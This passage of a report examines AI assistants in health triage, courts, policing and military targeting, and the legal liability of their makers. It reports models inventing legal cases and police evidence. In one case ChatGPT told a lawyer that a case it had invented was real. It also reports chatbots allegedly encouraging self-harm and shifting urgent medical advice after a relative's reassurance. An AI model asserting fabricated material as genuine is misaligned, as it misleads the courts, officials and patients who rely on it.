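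In a separate analysis of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. Including those answers in the main result would have made the error rate 17% (33 of 192), so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. The product seems to have recognised the classic emergencies but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

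Reassurance from friends or family also affected the advice. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were reasonable, it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

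The product's crisis banner, which links users to a suicide helpline, was also inconsistent. It appeared in all 16 versions of one vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 versions in which the same patient also reported normal test results. It appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes of this kind. It was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't, although having a method in mind usually makes the situation more serious.

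### How the answer format changed the result

The original prompts told ChatGPT Health to reply with one of four letters, which patients don't usually do, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much these instructions affected the results.

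The researchers first wrote 17 scenarios of their own and tested them on five models. In an asthma scenario, three of the models chose emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers concluded from this first study that the models' performance recovered in natural conversation.

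They have since withdrawn that general claim because a second study found evidence against it. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four formats, which differed in whether the prompt read like a test question or a patient's message and whether the model had to answer by choosing a letter.

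| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Answers within the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

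With the original prompts, the six models scored between 80.8% and 85.8% overall, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same vignettes. Overall scores changed little between formats, but the rate of under-triage in emergencies rose from 17% to 50% when the models received a patient's message and answered freely.

The scoring explains much of this increase. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models then had to convert this advice into one of the four letters. Since no letter meant "today", they often scored it as 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage received this score.

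The format may also have changed the advice itself. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score. A patient could also misunderstand what to do after reading four sentences with two conditions in them, and a letter score can't show that.

One failure persisted in every format. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. When he described only his symptoms, the models sent him to the emergency department in 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt, in 2 of 12 when they had to give only a letter, and almost never when they could answer freely.

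Doctors disagree about whether this was a mistake. The three physicians who set the answers for the original study relied on clinical guidelines and considered the case an emergency. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought same-day care was also defensible. Each of the four co-authored the study they judged for, so a panel of outside emergency doctors would settle the question better than more tests of the models.

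### What the two studies support together

The 52% figure describes one product's answers to many versions of two illnesses, in a format that patients don't use, so neither study shows that ChatGPT misses half of all emergencies. On the basic versions of those vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four. The critique by Fraile Navarro and colleagues doesn't show that assistants are safe for triage, either. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, and the six models they tested have since been replaced by newer ones.

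Their results also add to the concern about reassurance. They ran the symptom-only ketoacidosis case on Claude Opus 4.6 in all 16 original variations. The model recommended emergency care in all eight variations without a reassuring friend or relative, but in only one of the eight that included such a person. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Reassurance may therefore easily sway some models even in a clear emergency, which matters because worried people often mention what their family thinks.

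The critique doesn't address the findings on the crisis banner, so those stand as well. The banner is part of the product, so it wouldn't appear in a test that accesses a model directly. Whether it appears also doesn't depend on how anyone scores the answer.

Neither study measured a conversation. Most of the free-text answers in the critique depended on information the patient had yet to supply, and more than a third asked a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving models scripted replies to their questions before scoring the final advice. Scripted replies would be fairer to the models, but they would leave out people who answer badly or ignore the advice, as many did in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

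### A man who replaced salt with bromide

Published reports of patients injured after following an assistant's advice are rare. In August 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described one such case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment.

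Once the patient had improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide instead. Bromide was once common in sedatives, and too much of it can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

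The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong, because his symptoms and blood test fit and he got better with treatment. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what he asked or whether the answer contained a warning. He had studied nutrition at college and already wanted to eliminate chloride. He may also have read a correct statement about replacing chloride in something like a cleaning product and applied it to food.

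The doctors asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible, although the same question can produce different answers. He might still have become ill without ChatGPT, since he could have found the same idea through a search engine. The case is good evidence that an assistant can contribute to an injury of this kind, but not of how often this happens.

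Lawsuits describe other injuries. In one lawsuit, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT told him to "wait it out" when he had a blood clot in his lung.

### Evidence that assistants help

Individual stories of benefit have the same limits. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, the mother went to hospital, and she later recovered most of the vision in that eye. The warning may well have saved her sight, but OpenAI chose the story, and nobody knows what the family would have done without ChatGPT.

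Tan and colleagues at Google ran a larger test of a more modest use, preparing for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to guide them through the preparation. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guided version asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 adults and 866 conversations.

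| Result | Guided chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Doctors rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctors rated every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The first two results come from surveys that users completed after 460 of the conversations. The other two come from doctors who reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing which version had produced them. The difference in safety was not statistically significant. The doctors rated safety on a five-point scale and only a 4 or 5 counted as safe, so advice with a lower rating was not necessarily dangerous.

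The trial shows that the design of a conversation can make the same model more useful. The guided version may also help with the first loss Bean and colleagues found, because it asked people for facts they might have left out. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version was better than a notepad or no preparation at all. Only 59 people reported seeing a clinician by the two-week follow-up, too few to tell whether the guided version improved their visits.

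The people in the trial also differed from typical patients. They were Android users who had chosen to join a health study, and the researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a known mental health disorder. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the trial, and Google employees ran it. The results may still be right, but users' ratings were a poor guide to quality, since Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between them and doctors' ratings of the same conversations.

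As with mental health support, much depends on what people would do without an assistant. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. That is not much higher than the roughly 62% that would fall outside those hours if people asked evenly around the clock. Still, someone with chest pain at 11 p.m. may have to choose between an emergency department, a search engine and a chatbot.

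Some people also live far from care. In late 2025, ChatGPT received about 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the US more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. An assistant can't examine these users, but it could help them decide whether a long drive is necessary. Because good advice is especially valuable to them, a wrong answer does more harm. If an assistant advises someone to wait until tomorrow, the long drive gives them another reason to do so.

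The alternatives to an assistant are often imperfect too. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people without a model also chose the wrong course of action more often than not. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies that had tested older, rule-based triage software with real patients, and under-triage ranged from 2% to 17%. None of the four studies assessed adverse events. The review found no eligible study of a generative AI tool, and its database search ended in November 2025, before ChatGPT Health came out.

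### How regulators could test a health assistant

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that health assistants may need safety testing before release, as medical devices do. OpenAI also wants clearer rules for consumer devices that use AI, but objects to having to prove how well a product performs for every disease. That objection is reasonable for a product that answers questions about thousands of conditions. A regulator could instead require tests on a smaller set of dangerous conditions, including those that can worsen quickly, such as asthma.

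The FDA (2026) has asked for public comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including those built on general-purpose models. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering an approach partly inspired by how clinicians qualify. By November, patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

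The comparison with clinicians is useful only if the FDA copies the part of their training in which they treat real patients under supervision before practising alone. Models already pass medical exams, but Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people would do with a model's help. A supervised stage for assistants might begin with trials in which ordinary people use them on invented cases, then move to patients whose doctors can check the advice.

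Frequent updates also make review difficult. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a review that took longer than two months could have approved a model OpenAI had already replaced. The FDA is also considering ways to monitor products after release. OpenAI already tracks possible factual errors in its health answers and reports that the share of answers with at least one fell by 71% in two months. But that measure can't show whether a person with asthma went to hospital in time. To find out, researchers would need to follow users after the conversation ended or, with the users' permission, link their chats to medical records.

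## Use in courts, public offices and armed forces

When a lawyer, police officer or military planner relies on an AI assistant, any harm usually falls on someone else, who may never learn that anyone used AI. By contrast, a patient who follows an assistant's bad advice mostly risks their own health.

### How a draft becomes an official record

In these cases, someone with a deadline typically asks a familiar AI assistant, often the one that came with their office software, to find or write something. They paste the answer into a legal brief or an intelligence report under their own name. A superior reads the document and passes it on. When it reaches a judge or a committee, nothing in it shows which sentences came from a model.

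Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI at work, according to an industry survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In another survey, 96% of law students on summer placements used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Organisations designed their checks for documents that people write. A supervising lawyer looks for weak arguments and misread cases, but rarely for invented cases, because a junior lawyer who made one up would risk their career. A citation with a plausible name, court and date used to be good evidence that somebody had found the case, but a language model can generate these details just as easily for a case that doesn't exist.

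### Why people approve wrong answers

Psychologists were studying automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice, long before ChatGPT. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, they missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed the advice, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told the students that the gauges were always right.

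Professionals make similar mistakes with language models. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. Giving consultants a short training session on the model didn't help.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. Most participants were not soldiers and faced no consequences for wrong answers, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

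These experiments suggest that adding a human reviewer helps little if the reviewer starts from the machine's answer, though none of them reproduces an office in which one person signs what another has drafted. A reviewer who looks up each case, or forms a view before reading the recommendation, has independent evidence to check it against.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best count of invented citations in a public database of court decisions about them. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate UK tracker reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

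Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits filings that nobody challenged. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the US entries on 12 October, when the database held 2,184 cases worldwide.

| US cases in the database | Number |
|---|---|
| All cases | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
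| Cases involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer cases with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer cases with a fine or an order to pay costs | 158 |

People representing themselves account for 59% of the US cases. Many can't afford a lawyer or a commercial legal database to check citations. Among lawyers, the median payment was $3,000. The tool is usually unknown, but courts named ChatGPT most often.

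The largest payment was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases. The judge fined two lawyers, ordered them to pay some of the other side's legal fees and permanently dismissed their client's claims. The ABA Journal reports that he also held the client partly responsible, because the defendants said she had probably used the AI herself and her lawyers offered no evidence against this. Lawyers can therefore submit a model's fabrications to a court without using an AI assistant themselves.

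Charlotin thinks invented citations aren't a major problem and that there are few cases "all things considered". American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so the known examples are rare. He counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of that decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, because he probably added many earlier ones weeks or months after courts issued them. His figures imply that about 1,400 of the 2,334 cases date from before April 2026. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, which would leave only about 50 for the first seven weeks of a quarter that eventually reached 435.

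Better models could also replace obvious errors with less obvious ones. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Such an argument may cite only real cases, so looking up the citations won't reveal the problem.

### One case from prompt to penalty

The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases on whether Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, but his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to them.

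Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked it for cases that supported the argument. At least six of the cases it supplied did not exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases.

Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and the lawyers filed the opinions it generated. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It answered yes, but that couldn't verify the case because ChatGPT had invented it.

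In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He accepted that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, and found bad faith mainly because these lawyers had avoided the truth and misled the court after Avianca questioned the cases. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it was filed too late, so the invented cases may not have changed the outcome.

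Courts still value candour. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Courts are also losing patience with repeat offenders. That same month, a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case after a lawyer kept filing false citations (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026).

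These penalties show that courts can catch invented cases, largely because the other side has a reason to look up every citation. But Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that such cases waste the other party's time and money as well as the court's, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

### Mistakes in judges' own decisions

An invented case can end up in a ruling if neither the other side nor the judge looks it up. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that apparently did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, which saves time but gives the judge a finished document to approve.

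Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled decisions in July 2025. They later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the draft had gone out before the usual review.

An error in a ruling does more damage than one in a brief, because the losing party has to obey the ruling unless a court changes it. Such an error may also be harder to detect, because a judge reads both sides' briefs, but often nobody reviews the judge's decision unless a party can afford to appeal.

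### West Midlands Police and a match that never happened

Public bodies also make decisions without an opposing party to check the evidence. On 16 October 2025, a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It followed the advice of West Midlands Police, who relied heavily on accounts of disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

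After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report mentioning a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this, because the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

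*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the official police inspectorate's interim findings. Cooke compared several of the report's claims with Dutch records and interviews.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 for the match |
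| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| The disorder injured several Dutch officers | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |

Copilot did not cause all of these errors. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that, besides the match, some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Police had included material from an AI search in a letter to the safety group on 10 October.

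The invented match appeared eight days after the ban, so it could not have caused the original decision, but the claims in the letter came before the ban and could have contributed to it. Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the officers who recommended the ban would still have had them in mind. The police also had real reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against Maccabi fans, so the ban might have happened without Copilot.

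Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police's advice, and the MPs agreed. Officers already expected trouble from the visiting fans, and the false claims fitted that expectation. Some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare it. The MPs also criticised the safety group for not challenging the police, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

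The MPs saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. According to The Jewish Chronicle, an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before the report. The force later paused its use of Copilot. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

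### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, to help choose and plan its strikes. The software combines information from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and can suggest which unit should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

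*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, and planners may have picked some targets before the war, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. But it would have limited how carefully people could recheck the whole list.

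Maven is not a general-purpose assistant, but it draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what Claude contributed differ:

- US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes.
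- Claude worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, according to New York Times sources relayed by Futurism.
- Claude was part of a system that suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder summarises.

Suggesting a target is much more serious than summarising a report about one. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and none of them links a particular strike to something Claude wrote. Claude was not the only model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government stated in a court case that it had used Grok to support strikes on Iran.

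### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while the highest of the other counts is at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, according to Defense One's (2026) account of the Pentagon's preliminary investigation. Military records still labelled the site as a base when the war began. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but the military missed the note, partly because its computer systems did not share information.

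Journalists' sources disagree about how much to blame AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, although public information showed a school there. Reviewers could have made this mistake without any AI involvement. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's procedures, and cites a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them.

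Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to the software, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

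Both explanations could be correct. If the military's records were wrong, Maven could have worked as intended and still recommended a school. A reviewer who consulted the same records would have found no discrepancy. An extra human check helps in such a case only if the reviewer uses different evidence, such as a recent satellite image.

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven as one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. The headline therefore overstates the evidence. Even if Maven were to blame, that would not show that Claude was at fault, because Claude is only one of Maven's many parts.

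No public finding shows what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had been involved, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in later simulated trials run by the testing company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 treated a primary school in Iran as a legitimate target between 69% and 72% of the time. This suggests a recent model can make such a mistake, which is a good reason to test models before using them this way. But the trials were artificial and used a newer model, so they provide little evidence about what happened in February.

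### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. Its contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

The Pentagon argued that laws and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their equipment, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. It also said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic had ruled out. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It also thought the law did not yet account for AI, because the government can buy large amounts of data about people without a warrant, and a model could assemble that data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

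On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, Central Command reportedly used the company's model, Claude, in the attack on Iran, because it was so deeply built into military systems that replacing it would take months.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's label. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. These interim rulings did not settle how much control a developer can keep over military uses of its model.

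Both sides had reasonable arguments, but their dispute had little to do with the kind of risk that Minab illustrates. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, so Claude, as reportedly used in Iran, would not have counted as a fully autonomous weapon. Even if Anthropic had won on both points, Claude could still have helped a hurried officer choose a target from old records.

### Unforeseen or merely untested

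AI companies could probably have foreseen these uses. OpenAI advertised GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam in March 2023, the same month Schwartz's firm filed its brief. Microsoft sells Copilot to organisations for searching and drafting. Anthropic built a version of Claude for national security customers, so it planned for military use.

Nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake, such as one about a football match on a certain date, but a developer or a police force can test for mistakes without predicting them. A force could ask 50 analysts to prepare reports on past events with Copilot, then count the false statements that survive their usual review. If the review missed half of them, the force would know before a real decision depended on such a report. This would test the whole process, as the trials of health advice did with patients, whereas a bar exam tests only the model.

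No developer could run such a test for every profession that uses its assistant. But law and policing are common enough uses to justify one, and a police force that knows how its own staff work may be better placed than Microsoft to run it.

### Whether specialised tools do better

Specialised tools reduce some errors, but their answers still need checking. In a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites, legal research tools that search real case law before answering gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison, did worse. Companies have since updated these legal products, so today's rates may be lower.

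Lawyers can also trust a specialised tool too much because it comes from a familiar legal publisher. In April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product made for lawyers, a US appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool.

The best remedy for invented citations may be a simple program that looks up each case in a database of real ones. Hicks describes free tools that do this. They can catch a case that doesn't exist, but a lawyer still has to read the real cases to find out whether they support the argument.

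The output of military software is harder to check than a legal citation. Maven was built for military use, yet in 2024 its algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly only about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center. Even perfect recognition would not have been enough at Minab, because recognizing a building does not show what it is now used for. A lawyer can look up a doubtful case in minutes, and a court can correct a ruling on appeal, but a planner may need new intelligence to find out whether children are inside a building, and has to get it before the strike.

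## Who is held responsible

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing answers to the judge for it, whichever program wrote it. It is much less clear when the company that made the assistant has to pay for harm. Most of the lawsuits that will help decide this are in the United States, where plaintiffs rely mainly on rules that courts and legislatures made for older products and for advertising. The European Union has written rules specifically for AI, but they mostly cover what companies must do in advance, and compensation falls under other laws.

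### What a plaintiff has to prove

Plaintiffs use four main legal theories against developers. All four appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which the state filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove | A likely dispute about assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | Whether a safer design was feasible |
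| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and this caused the harm | Whether the user would have heeded a warning |
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, was careless and so caused the harm | What a careful developer would have done |
| Deceptive claims of safety | The company said or left out something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Whether a slogan is specific enough to be false |

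Claims of defective design appeal to plaintiffs because liability is strict, so they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have designed it more safely. Florida describes the safer designs only vaguely, for example as a chatbot without the features that cause harm.

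Adam Raine's parents allege, more specifically, that OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations when its systems detected suicidal thoughts. If they can prove this, it will be hard for OpenAI to argue that the alternative was not feasible. OpenAI could still argue that the alternative was not safer, because ending the conversation may abandon someone in a crisis.

To support its failure-to-warn claim, Florida points to advertisements that don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might bring up self-harm or violence unprompted. A warning might well have persuaded a parent to keep a child off ChatGPT, but it would probably have had less effect on an adult who had used it every day for months.

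Warnings can also protect a developer from liability. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes and because he had soon realised the answer was false.

Negligence depends on how the company behaved, so internal test results and release schedules are important evidence. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning helps plaintiffs argue that the company could foresee the danger. The estimate doesn't show that OpenAI was careless, because a careful company would also try to measure the problem.

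Some plaintiffs apply the standards of licensed professions to AI assistants. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

To prove deception under Florida's consumer protection law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. It doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest question about cause. OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity is probably too general for a court to call false, but its claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is much easier to test.

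The penalties could be very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known its conduct was deceptive. If a million users saw a misleading advertisement, a court could count one violation, for which the penalty would be trivial for OpenAI, or a million, for which the maximum would be $10 billion.

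### Whether an assistant is a product

Strict liability generally applies to products, not services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the courts agree, families can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that OpenAI was careless.

Older cases give some support to both sides. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they picked, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and in 1991 a US appeals court held that it was not strictly liable because the book's ideas were not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

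A false answer from ChatGPT about a mushroom looks a lot like a false page in that book. The comparison is weaker when the complaint is about the software around the answer, such as a memory feature or a missing age check. It also matters that the publisher only printed someone else's book, whereas OpenAI trained the model that generated the answer.

A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app, which matters for any developer whose model runs inside another company's product.

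Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after that ruling. This is fair in that the judge was only deciding which claims could continue. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain of causation

A company that makes a dangerous product may not be legally responsible for what someone does after using it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between earlier carelessness and the death, but they have made exceptions, such as when the defendant was responsible for the person's care or caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control their actions. Plaintiffs may try to invoke these exceptions by arguing that ChatGPT fostered dependence or delusion, but there is still little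 evidence that chatbots cause these problems rather than worsen them.

Liability for violence against others depends more on what the company could foresee. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no legal duty to alert anyone.

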